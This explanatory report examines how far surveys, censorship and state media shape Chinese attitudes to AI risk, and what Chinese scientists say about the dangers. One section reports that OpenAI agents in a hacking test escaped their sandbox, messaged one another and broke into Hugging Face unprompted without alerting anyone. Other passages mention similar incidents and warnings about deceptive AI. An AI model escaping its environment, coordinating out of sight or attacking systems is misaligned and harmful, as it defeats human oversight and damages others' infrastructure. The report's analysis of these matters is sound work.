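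A respondent who answers "2" might mean railways and scooters, or railways and AI, and the researchers can't tell which. This protection fails for anyone who counts none of the items or all of them, so the list includes railways, which nearly everyone likes, and gambling, which few people would call good for the country. The method also assumes that people count honestly and that seeing AI on the list doesn't change what they think of the other items.

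This privacy makes the estimate less precise, because only half the respondents see the sensitive item and their answers combine it with four other items. If the variance of the count is 1, meaning that answers typically lie about one item away from the average, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 12 percentage points. For a direct question to 1,000 people, 80% of whom agree, it is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 2.5 points. The 10-point gap in the example could therefore be due to chance alone.

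A list experiment would need 25 times as many people to match the direct question's precision, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Blair and colleagues put the ratio at about 14, using averages from real list experiments and a direct question with evenly split answers. A direct question can therefore come closer to the truth even when some people lie. With 1,000 respondents, a list experiment is the better choice only if the direct question's bias exceeds 5.6 points, according to *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*.

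### Experiments on support for the government

Across 21 studies, people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by 14.2 points on average, according to the same errata. Results in China range from much less than that to about twice as much.

*Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) reports four list experiments from an online survey, each covering a different common measure of regime support. Direct questions produced 16 to 22 percentage points more support than the list experiments. The version of the paper published in 2019 puts the gap at about 25 points, which is the figure Truex gives.

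Carter, Carter and Schick (The China Quarterly) ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each in 2020. Truex reports that about 95% said they supported Xi when asked directly, but the list experiment estimated support at only 65–70%.

In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 people online soon after China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018. One list asked respondents how many of four groups they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Other respondents saw the same list with either the central government or their local government added as a fifth item. A separate experiment measured support for ending the term limit.

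Two list experiments used face-to-face interviews with national samples. Wenfang Tang ran one in the Chinese part of the World Values Survey in 2012–13. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) analyses the other, from 2015, in which 12,156 people said how many groups on a list they trusted. The list included doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers, and for half the sample it also included county or district officials.

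| Experiment | What people supported or trusted | Asked directly | By list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Central government | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
| Li and colleagues, 2015 | County or district officials | 38% | 23% | 14 points |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Local government | 72% | 67% | 5 points |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Central government | 90% | 77% | 14 points |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Ending the term limit | 60% | 37% | 23 points |
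| Carter, Carter and Schick, 2020 | Xi Jinping | About 95% | 65–70% | 25–30 points |

Nicholson and Huang's three results come from the same respondents, so they are easiest to compare. The gap grew as the subject became more sensitive, from local government to the central government to Xi's freedom to stay in office. The term-limit result excludes people who answered the direct question neutrally. If people adjust their answers this much from one question to the next, no standard correction can be applied to a poll about AI.

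Tang's small gap may mean that people were franker in 2012, or that the list hid their answers less well. Interviewers have reported seeing respondents count the items on their fingers. Li and colleagues' gap is also uncertain, because they took the direct figure from a different survey, which used a scale from 0 to 10. They counted 6 and above as trust, and a different cut-off would have changed the gap.

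Li and colleagues also found that insincere answers can create false patterns. When asked directly, people with health insurance reported more trust in local officials than people without it, but this link disappeared in the list experiment. Insincere answers could similarly inflate the apparent link between optimism about AI and confidence in the government's safeguards, because a respondent who gives the standard answer to both questions adds to the correlation even if she believes neither answer.

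Most of these experiments still found majority support for the central government or its leader. Truex concludes that support is almost certainly inflated but broad.

### Fear, manners or real trust

Some researchers think fear explains little of the high reported trust. In *Who is afraid of the Chinese state?* (Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang, 2018), adults in China rated television advertisements more favourably after seeing the name of a central Party institution. They didn't connect the advertisements with the state, so they had no reason to flatter the state in their ratings. Those who responded this way also reported more trust in the government, which suggests that their trust was at least partly real.

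This is good evidence that many people feel warmly towards the state, but it doesn't show how many others pretend to. A population could easily contain both groups, and an average rise in the ratings of advertisements would not separate them.

Researchers in another experiment told some respondents that the Communist Party was behind the survey. These respondents neither skipped more questions nor reported more trust in the political system than people who met an ordinary interviewer, according to a passage quoted in Hickel's *Support for government in China*. Hickel, a commentator, sees this and similar findings as reasons to believe the high levels of reported support. But people who already assume that the state can read any survey would have no reason to change their answers when told that the Party is behind one.

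Frightened people might also refuse to answer instead of lying. Shen and Truex tested this in *In Search of Self-Censorship* by comparing how often people skip sensitive and harmless questions. For example, if 12% skipped a question about confidence in the government and 3% skipped one about life satisfaction, the difference of 9 percentage points may come from people avoiding politics. They found no unusual avoidance in many authoritarian countries, which makes widespread pretence there less plausible, but China was an exception. Truex estimates that roughly 10% of Chinese citizens don't feel comfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime on surveys.

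The online panels used for AI polls are mostly young and educated, and such respondents may skip few questions but still give many insincere answers. Younger Chinese respondents skip sensitive questions about as rarely as people in Western democracies do. In the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, educated and better-off people seldom refused to answer but were more likely to falsify their answers. Robinson and Tannenberg also found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents.

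Manners also affect what respondents say. Nicholson and Huang measured how much people adapt their behaviour to make a good impression. Those who adapted most overstated their trust in the central government more than others did, so praising Beijing may be partly a social norm. Nicholson and Huang found no such pattern for the term limit, where they think people misreported their views mainly out of fear. Questions about AI are usually less risky for respondents, so manners and exam habits probably affect the answers more than fear does.

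### Which AI questions are sensitive

Respondents can easily guess the approved answer to "Is AI good for the country?" In its AI+ plan, the government aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and promises "higher-quality, beautiful lives", The Star reported. The approved answer to whether AI could become more intelligent than humans is much harder to guess, and respondents who can't guess it have no reason to lie to please the state.

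The table applies that reasoning to common questions. Its last column is a judgement, because nobody has tested these questions.

| Question | Answer the state seems to prefer | Risk of insincere answers |
|---|---|---|
| Are the government's safeguards on AI adequate? | Yes | High |
| Is AI good for the country? | Yes | Fairly high |
| Should the government regulate AI? | Yes | Fairly high |
| Will AI take your job? | Probably no | Moderate |
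| Could people lose control of AI? | Unclear, since leaders both promote AI and warn about it | Fairly low |
| Could AI surpass human intelligence? | None | Low |

An older experiment supports treating jobs as a less sensitive topic than the government. For *Do Citizens in Authoritarian Countries Censor Themselves?* (Dai 2014), students recruited respondents in the Beijing subway. People hid their views mainly on fundamental political issues and were franker about economic ones. This is consistent with the 2024 scientific literacy survey, in which many respondents told a state institute that AI would replace their jobs.

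Dai also found that government employees censored themselves more than others. That may be one reason why officials and civil servants were the most likely to reject this idea in the 2024 survey, although the reason may simply be that their jobs are secure.

Questions become more sensitive when the technology belongs to the state. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka 2023) combined online surveys about facial recognition, contact-tracing apps and China's social credit system, which rewards and punishes people for their conduct. Up to 10% of Chinese respondents were clear doubters, compared with about 20% in the US and Britain and 30% in Germany. People who distrusted their government were more likely to be doubters. So some Chinese respondents criticise state technology openly, but others may have hidden their doubts. If another 14% did so, China's share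 could be as high as 24%, above the American share.

National loyalty can also affect answers. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* describes interviews in which 17 of 20 Chinese users strongly preferred Chinese AI tools, and one called local AI "ours". Someone who feels that way may hear "Do you trust AI?" as a question about China. Her answer would be sincere, but we would learn little from it about how safe she thinks the technology is.

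### Could insincerity explain the optimism?

In the Melbourne survey, 69% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans were optimists. If Chinese respondents exaggerated their optimism by 14 points, the average exaggeration of support for authoritarian regimes, the true Chinese figure would be 55%. If they exaggerated by 30 points, the top of the range for exaggerated support for Xi, it would be 39%, still slightly above the American figure.

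The correction could be larger if the adults whom panels miss are also less optimistic. In the earlier example, including them lowered the Chinese figure to 59%. Subtracting 14 points leaves 45%, and subtracting 30 leaves 29%, which is below the American level. The gap could therefore disappear, but only if people are as reluctant to criticise AI as to criticise Xi. That seems very unlikely, especially as some of the Melbourne respondents were judging software for hospitals or recruitment.

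Preference falsification also does not easily explain the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' finding that optimism fell between 2019 and 2023. The state promoted AI throughout that period, and growing pressure to agree should have raised reported optimism. The fall is probably real, and the true fall may be larger than the reported one. For the same reason, an answer that contradicts the official line is generally more trustworthy than one that repeats it.

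### The students who gave their WeChat IDs

The students at Tsinghua and Peking universities who gave WeChat IDs to receive payment could easily imagine someone tracing their answers. Corvino and Li treated the responses as anonymous, but they acknowledge that fear could have affected the results and that they could do little to control for it. In their view, most questions were apolitical, but the ones about government regulation and cooperation with the United States were not. On both topics, the majority gave the answer the government prefers.

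The share of students who wanted the government to regulate AI may therefore be lower than the reported 85%. Subtracting 14 points would still leave 71%, so the finding that most students want regulation probably holds.

Other answers suggest that the students were fairly frank. Their most common top worry, surveillance or loss of privacy, concerns something the state does. Some may have been thinking of companies, but a student who wanted to avoid politics could easily have picked misinformation instead. A third of the students also supported a worldwide pause, which goes against the official enthusiasm for AI.

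In a forum discussion of the survey, one of its authors recalled that students had been "incredibly casual" about filling it in and mostly amused, because personal surveys are rare in China. Corvino and Li hadn't asked any Chinese authority for approval and had no trouble. This is weak evidence that the students answered sincerely. A relaxed student can still give the standard answer, and students who were nervous about sharing an ID could have closed the page without anyone noticing.

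Political pressure is least likely to have distorted the answers about superhuman AI and extinction, because those answers neither praise nor criticise the Party. The students' low level of worry about extinction is therefore more likely to reflect what they believed, and their beliefs depended partly on what they had been able to read.

A future survey could test the effect of WeChat IDs directly. Researchers could ask a random half of the students for an ID before the questions and tell the other half that they would be paid through an anonymous code. If the two halves answered differently about regulation but similarly about superhuman AI, the gap on regulation would show roughly how much traceability matters.

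### What a list experiment on AI would have to ask

Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on attitudes to AI in China. A useful one would include at least two sensitive statements, such as "The government is doing enough to protect people from the risks of AI" and "AI is good for the country", and one that is probably not sensitive, such as "AI will one day be more intelligent than humans". If direct questions found more agreement than the list experiment on the first two statements but not the third, political or social pressure would be the likely reason. A similar gap on all three would suggest a fault in the method or a general habit of agreeing.

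The harmless statements should concern private tastes that nobody can check, and some should express opposing preferences. Most people who agree with "I would rather go on holiday by the sea" will disagree with "I would rather go on holiday in the mountains", so the pair adds about one to almost everyone's count. This reduces the variance of the counts, and halving that variance would cut the 12-point margin of error in the earlier example to about 9 points.

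Blair and colleagues also describe a double list experiment, in which everyone sees two different lists and the sensitive statement appears on one of them at random. Every respondent then helps to measure the sensitive view, which cuts the variance roughly in half again.

Even so, a study using a single list with a variance of 1 would need about 4,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap on one statement. About 1,800 would be in each of the two list groups, and 1,000 would answer the direct question. The same people could respond to several statements, but comparing Party members with everyone else, or farmers with graduates, would take many more people.

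The same lists should go to Americans, who may also adjust their answers about AI to please an interviewer. Suppose direct questions overstated optimism by 12 points in China and 4 points in the US. Insincerity would then account for 8 points of the difference in reported optimism between the two countries, not 12.

A foreign-funded version would have to name the approving authority on its first page, which might make respondents more cautious before they reached the lists. A Chinese institution could avoid this. The 2024 scientific literacy survey was more than three times the size required, and its interviewers could let each person they visit count in private on a tablet.

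## What people in China can read and say about AI risk

People who answer a survey honestly are unlikely to report worrying about a danger they have never heard of. In China, the party-state runs the main news outlets, tells social media platforms what to delete and is also one of AI's biggest promoters.

### Good news, with warnings

State media mostly present AI as a source of growth and a national achievement, but they also warn about its dangers. In March 2026, installing the AI agent OpenClaw became a craze known as "raising crayfish" and one of the most discussed topics on the microblogging platform Weibo. Xinhua responded with an introduction to the software that included a risk warning, according to Global Times' *China's state news media issues security warning over OpenClaw* (2026).

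Warnings about extinction also appear in Chinese state media. On 10 September 2026 the state-run news site Guangming Online carried a report from the Global Times, a state newspaper, about three researchers at Anthropic who feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The headline, as translated in David Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, included the words "Doomsday Warning".

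Readers in China also see reasons to distrust the people warning about AI risk. The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that Global Times called Amodei's proposed slowdown a "Cold War playbook" against China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) made a similar charge about his motives, but that article was in English and mainly for foreigners, so it is weaker evidence of what people in China read.

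Chatbots are another source of information with political limits. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) reports that Moonshot's model Kimi K3 avoided answering its questions about Xi, the Communist Party and the events of 4 June 1989. Such a model might still discuss superintelligence freely.

### What censors remove

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) gives several examples of censored writing about AI. Wang also accepts that people can complain online about fraud, bad products and lost jobs, especially if they present their criticism as a call for responsible governance. The table combines these examples with the Global Times article on extinction and the crash posts that The Star reported.

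| Subject | What happened |
|---|---|
| Scams, bad products, lost jobs | People can complain online |
| Crashes of self-driving cars | Posts attracted wide attention, then censors removed some |
| Foreign AI tools | Censors removed articles urging the government to allow them |
| China as an "AI island" cut off from the world | Censors removed articles raising the question |
| AI in the creative industries | Censors removed articles warning that the quality of work would fall |
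| State surveillance | Authorities deleted a law professor's posts and suspended her account |
| AI destroying humanity | State media reported the warning |

An article about the quality of AI-made art is riskier to publish than one about the end of humanity because it questions something the government is promoting now, while the extinction warning came from Americans and was about American companies. None of Wang's examples involves loss of control, so they don't show that censors treat the subject as forbidden.

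Criticizing the state's own use of AI is far more dangerous. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, objected in 2019 to facial recognition in Beijing's subway. She later warned that big-data surveillance and a proposed national online identity system would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. State media attacked her, and Wang argues that such reprisals are why few others speak up. Even jokes can attract the police, who questioned a man who had dressed as a surveillance camera for Halloween in Shanghai in 2023. Other costumes that year mocked other policies, and the crackdown that followed wasn't only about cameras.

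### Complaining and organising

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013), the best-known study of Chinese censorship, found that censors were less concerned with criticism than with the potential for collective action. King, Pan and Roberts built a system that downloaded millions of posts from nearly 1,400 social media services before censors could reach them, then checked which posts disappeared across 85 topics. When discussion of a topic surged, they compared the share of posts removed during the surge with the share removed at other times.

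Lantern, which makes software for getting round internet censorship, summarises the results. The share of posts removed rose by an average of 27 percentage points when a surge of posts was about an event with potential for collective action, such as a protest. It fell by one point when the surge was about a government policy and by four when it was about other news. Censors removed about 80% of posts during the collective-action events, whether the posts supported or criticised the state, compared with about 10% on other topics. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* gives the example of the artist Ai Weiwei, whose arrest in April 2011 led to a surge of posts and a sharp increase in censorship.

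Suppose a taxi driver in Wuhan writes a post saying that driverless cars have halved his income and that city officials don't care. By this logic, his post would probably stay up. If he added that drivers should all park outside the company's office on Friday, censors would probably delete it, along with any post from a fan of driverless taxis calling for a rival gathering. People could then see that many others were angry but couldn't organize anything with them.

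Lao's case doesn't fit this pattern well, because Wang doesn't describe her as calling for any gathering. It fits better with a rival view, discussed in *Dilemma of Criticism*, that the Party bans news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, re-examined the 2013 finding in light of the government's practice of asking the public for comments. If officials had invited much of the criticism that survived, uninvited criticism may be less safe than the averages suggest. The posts also date from 2011, before Xi took power, and Wang describes a steady tightening since then.

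### When people learn what the news left out

An experiment on the social credit system offers the best evidence that missing information raises support for a technology in China. Surveys had found that almost 80% of citizens supported this scheme of rewards and punishments. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) tested whether that support depended on people not knowing about the system's political uses.

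In 2019 they surveyed 750 students at three universities in different parts of China and randomly divided them into four groups. One group read about the system keeping order, for instance by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about it repressing people, for instance by punishing a citizen who had criticised the government. A third read about both, and the control group read about neither.

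Stanford SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* reports average support for the system of 7.5 out of 10. Learning about repression lowered students' support by 12%, or about 0.9 points. Reading about public order didn't raise it, perhaps because students already knew the information. The drop was larger among students who got their information only from state media, and the researchers suggest that the news about repression shocked them more.

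State media had given those students little warning. Xu and colleagues read 646 news reports from three of the most important state outlets and classified only 2.8% as negative. Only one sentence in one article mentioned possible political repression, although at least ten local governments had rules for punishing petitioners and protesters through the system. A separate online survey of 2,028 people found more support among those who had learned about the system from state media. That link alone proves little, because people who already trust the state may prefer its news. The experiment doesn't have this problem.

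Support after the bad news was still about 6.6 out of 10. As an illustration, a similar effect on optimism about AI would lower the Chinese average in the Melbourne survey from 5.1 to about 4.5 on its seven-point scale, still above the US average of 3.7. The students read only one short description, and years of more critical news might change minds much more. The effect could also be smaller, because people can try a chatbot for themselves, whereas few students would have seen the social credit system punish a critic.

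### "Control, not consent"

Wang argues that China's AI debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". In the United States, unions fight workplace monitoring and job losses, environmentalists oppose data centres, and parents sue chatbot makers over their children's suicides. These groups turn private worries into public pressure. China permits no independent unions, and since Xi came to power the government has crushed independent advocacy groups, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. A translator who has lost half her income can complain online but has no union to take up her case.

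Wang also describes a vicious circle in which AI surveillance makes it harder for people to organise against it. The state can watch people as they find one another, communicate and act together. Some small groups remain. The Star reported that a Chinese feminist group had drawn attention to online tutorials for making sexually explicit deepfakes, but its attempts to report the images failed.

This explains well why China has no visible movement against AI, but it doesn't establish what people privately think, because there would be just as little visible resistance if most of them were content. Wang fairly concludes that the lack of visible resistance "hardly reflects genuine public consensus", but it isn't evidence of hidden opposition either.

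People also have good reasons to like the AI they use. Medical chatbots help patients avoid long hospital queues, and assistants inside map and shopping apps suggest where to eat or which shoes to buy. Companies have given away money and luxury cars to attract users. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a Shanghai business school, told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Star, that Chinese consumers feel these benefits, while unemployment and inequality still seem remote.

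National pride also affects how people in China talk about AI. When the Chinese company ByteDance released the video generator Seedance 2.0, Hollywood filmmakers feared for their jobs, but the Chinese director Jia Zhangke used it to make a short film. A leading hashtag on Chinese social media was about Seedance being "praised to the skies overseas".

Wang's explanation and this one probably best explain different opinions. Someone who saved two hours at the hospital by using a chatbot knows firsthand that it helped, so censorship can't account for much of her enthusiasm for it. But she can learn almost nothing from that experience about whether people could control a far more capable system. On that question she depends on what others write, so the party-state has much more influence over her answer.

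### What Weibo users wrote before the break-ins

Researchers at Peking University have published one of the largest studies of what Chinese social media users write about AI. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) draws on 595,403 Weibo posts from January 2023 to the start of September 2024. Software picked out about 152,000 of these posts on AI's effects on society and sorted them by topic and tone.

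Work and productivity was the most common topic, coming up in 37% of these posts. The next five were the future of humans and AI, creative work, misinformation and deepfakes, regulation, and education, at 11% to 15% each. Lai and colleagues had a separate category for long-term and existential risk, but they don't list it among the most common.

Of the Weibo posts about long-term and existential risk, 62% were negative, compared with 83% of those about misinformation and deepfakes. Lai and colleagues found no systematic change in tone over the 20 months once they allowed for changes in topics and search terms. A negative post doesn't necessarily express fear, however, and the software that classified tone made mistakes, agreeing with human coders on 80% of a sample of 200 posts.

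The 62% figure describes posts, not people. Lai and colleagues had no stable account identifiers, so they couldn't tell how many people had written the posts. They found the posts using 18 search terms, and a burst of discussion about deepfakes in late August 2024 changed the mix of posts. The sample leaves out people who don't post. It probably also leaves out posts that censors deleted, because Lai and colleagues, unlike King and colleagues, didn't try to save posts before censors reached them.

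### A rogue agent from America

In July 2026, Chinese readers got a vivid example of loss of control when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents a test of hacking skills. They found ways out of their closed environment, left messages for one another and reached the internet before breaking into the platform. No human had told them to attack it, and none of the agents alerted anyone, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics.

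Chinese outlets covered the break-in prominently and called it *shikong* (失控), or "loss of control". Jiemian News used the word in the headline of *OpenAI模型测试出现失控，入侵Hugging Face基础设施* (2026), published on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. In August the technology outlet Zimubang covered the agents' messages in *人类最恐惧的事情还是发生了* (2026), whose title means "What humanity fears most has happened after all". An account on the news portal Sina described similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta in *OpenAI等AI模型被曝“越界”* (2026), and asked whether AI's defences were still reliable. Coverage continued into mid-September, when Cailian Press' *再添新线索* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts as early as May.

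Much of the coverage treated the break-in as a story about America. ChinaTalk found that state-led channels on Weibo amplified one hashtag about OpenAI losing control and another about Hugging Face turning to a Chinese model for help. Leading American models had refused to analyse data from the attack because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Xinhua wrote that the model had "saved the day". Experts quoted in an English-language Global Times article, *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), presented the episode as an argument for open models and international cooperation.

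This exaggerated the role of GLM-5.2, which ChinaTalk concludes Hugging Face mostly used to investigate the attack afterwards. Reuters had made a similar claim, writing of a Chinese model reining in a rogue agent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). ChinaTalk adds that Beijing need not have ordered the patriotic angle, because Chinese media know that nationalism sells.

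Other state coverage was more sober. Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, reported in neutral, technical language that the agents had attacked without instructions and that safety researchers could no longer avoid the problem. A day later Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel under CCTV, accused Anthropic of passing off commercial competition as a matter of safety, and called for a scientific definition of safety threats that both countries could accept.

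Loss of control therefore became a prominent news topic, but it is unclear whether many people worried about it. Nobody appears to have published a count of Weibo posts about the break-in, and the hashtags are a poor measure of spontaneous interest because the state led efforts to promote them. People who followed them might have concluded that AI in general is dangerous, or only that American AI is. Comparing this coverage with coverage of Moonshot's incident in August would help show how far Chinese media present loss of control as a foreign problem.

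*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes the response to a viral September post in which Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, attacked Anthropic and imagined AI leading to either communism or a cyberpunk dystopia. Liu cut short the passage on communism for fear that censors would block the post, but five days later it was still online and had received sympathetic coverage, including from a state-owned outlet. Commenters overwhelmingly supported Liu, and some dismissed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's talk of major AI risks as alarmism. But most commenters were technology enthusiasts who had sought out an engineer's blog, and people who had only seen the hashtags may have reacted quite differently.

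## What Chinese scientists and AI companies say about the dangers

Some of China's most eminent computer scientists have given warnings at least as stark as Amodei's, though outsiders often don't know this. In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken, from a Washington defence think tank, told the US Congress he suspected there was "no parallel conversation going on in the PRC" about AI's risks. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes Chinese speeches that prove him wrong. It is unclear how many AI researchers in China share the worry, because nobody appears to have surveyed a representative sample of them.

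### Two surveys of researchers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked AI researchers around the world when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was 30 years for Asian respondents and 74 years for North Americans. The median for China was 28 years. Forecasts did not vary with researchers' seniority or citation count.

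The survey grouped respondents by where they had been undergraduates, so an "Asian" respondent might have been a Peking University graduate working in California. Someone who expects human-level machines by 2044 may also be looking forward to them, so an early forecast doesn't necessarily indicate fear. Across all regions, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks and 12% wanted less. The forecasts are now mostly of historical interest because they were made six years before ChatGPT was released.

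A more recent survey, from University College London, included about 300 people working in China but didn't report their answers separately. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 replies from June and July 2024. The researchers emailed almost 100,000 people who had recently published AI papers in English, and about 5% completed the survey. The questionnaire was also only in English, and engineers at companies such as DeepSeek couldn't have been invited unless they had published such a paper.

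O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents to name the one thing that worried them most about AI. About 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values and under human direction). If respondents in China answered at the same rates as everyone else, only about ten of them named existential risk. The question also would not record the concern of a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried more about fraud.

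### Who has warned, and of what

Andrew Yao has been among the bluntest Chinese scientists about the dangers of AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said, in a speech quoted by Singer and colleagues. A year later, he warned that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people."

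Zeng Yi, who ran the surveys on strong AI and the pause, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that nobody had given superintelligence a practical reason to protect humankind. Zeng said in an interview the next year that superintelligence might see humans the way humans see ants. On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng said there was still no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

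Zeng's remarks and Yao's warning about deception come from a collection by MIRI, an American organisation that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI picked them to show that China is willing to cooperate, so the collection leaves out anything more relaxed that the same people said. In July 2026, for example, Yao spoke at the World AI Conference again, on AI in science. China Newsweek's *知名院士，发出警醒* ("Famous academician sounds a warning", 2026) reports his warning that researchers must adapt quickly and learn to work in teams with AI, and doesn't mention extinction. The subject of the session may explain that omission, so it is weak evidence that Yao has become less worried.

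Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor who helped found the field of AI in China, said in a 2022 speech that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. Zhang gave the example of neural networks, whose behaviour is hard to predict or explain. People had expected to lose control only once robots approached human intelligence, Zhang said. Zhang has also said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them. Zhang has some commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells tools for protecting AI systems.

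These scientists disagree about what to do. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but later said that one should build stronger shields rather than dull a spear for fear of its sharpness. BAAI has produced little research on such defenses.

Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposes a "45-degree law", which says that safety and capability should advance together, along a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. It is a good slogan, but it is hard to use as a measure because safety and capability have no common unit, so the angle depends on how each axis is scaled. Still, Zhou has put resources into the idea, and his laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

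Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin focus on rules and funding for AI safety. Xue chaired the committee that published ethical norms in 2021 calling for AI to always remain under human control. In April 2026, Xue complained that the world's many agreements on AI were fragmented. Zhang, a Tsinghua dean and former president of the search company Baidu, wants AI companies to spend a minimum share of their resources on safety. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that Zhang and two other prominent figures in Chinese AI suggested between 10% and 20%.

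Chinese officials have heard warnings about AGI from scientists they consult. Wen Gao wrote in two Party newspapers that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity", though a few months later, in 2024, he called it a distant possibility. Zhu Songchun, who heads an AGI institute in Beijing, described the risk of losing control in a speech to delegates of the country's top political advisory body.

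Some evidence suggests that the scientists mean what they say. Most of the speeches by Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad, so they were unlikely to be propaganda aimed at foreigners. In 2015, two years before the government published its national AI plan, Huang wrote about machines overtaking the human brain, and there was no official line on superintelligence to repeat. Still, prominent people in China rarely contradict Party policy, and some may talk about catastrophe to appear farsighted.

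### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese and Western scientists have also issued warnings together. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, the Canadian Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists five meetings so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London.

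The Beijing statement of March 2024 was the most specific of the early ones. According to Silicon UK, it warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes" and compared the cooperation needed to the efforts that prevented nuclear war. The participants agreed on five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive the people overseeing it.

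Later that year in Venice, the scientists added a way to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to show their national authorities that a system would not cross them. The London Declaration of 2026 warned of losing control over increasingly autonomous AI.

Besides Yao and Xue, the signatories of the first two statements included Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, who signed in a personal capacity. Their signatures are more surprising than a professor's, because the red lines could delay or block products their companies want to sell. But the organisers chose whom to invite, so we can't tell from the statements how many other executives would have signed.

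The Chinese signatures on the October 2025 open statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence don't show how common that view is among Chinese scientists. Anyone could sign, and a scientist who didn't may have disagreed, feared trouble at work or never heard of it.

### The sceptics

Scientists who think the danger is remote have little reason to organise conferences about it, so their views are harder to document. Many doubt that present methods will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). A sceptic may think that training current systems on more data with more chips will only produce better imitations of what already exists. This doubt is not unique to China. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an international survey of 475 members of an AI association, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

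If the sceptics are right about the methods, it is too early to fear superintelligence, and safety researchers should concentrate on fraud, bias and unreliable software. In the University College London survey, 1% of respondents who doubted that AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 5% of those who thought it inevitable.

But a system doesn't have to be generally intelligent to escape control. Zhang Bo thinks today's learning methods are badly flawed and that a new generation of AI must combine them with explicit knowledge. He is worried because the flaws make systems unpredictable. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got out of their test environment, whether or not they were AGI.

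Other sceptics accept that the danger is real but rank it below more immediate ones. A major state-affiliated think tank treated loss of control of AGI as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. That ranking is defensible for a regulator with a small staff and thousands of cloned-voice scams to deal with, but only if near-term likelihood matters more than severity and there will be time to change priorities later.

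The idea that worrying about extinction is a Western preoccupation has some support. The most outspoken Chinese scientists belong to international networks, and Singer and colleagues describe how foreign statements and summits helped make AI safety a respectable policy topic in China. But concern among Chinese technical experts goes back to at least the late 2010s, well before those summits. Younger researchers also follow the same online debates as their counterparts in San Francisco, so it is hard to separate Western worries from Chinese ones.

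Scientists may also oppose a slowdown because it would hold China back. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes how Chinese developers are short of advanced chips and still train their best models largely on foreign hardware. American companies have the most chips and the strongest models, so they would keep their lead if every company stopped today. A Chinese researcher could reasonably distrust an American company's proposal to stop while sharing its fears about the technology. This objection applies much less to a rule that every developer must spend a tenth of its budget on safety.

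### How many researchers agree?

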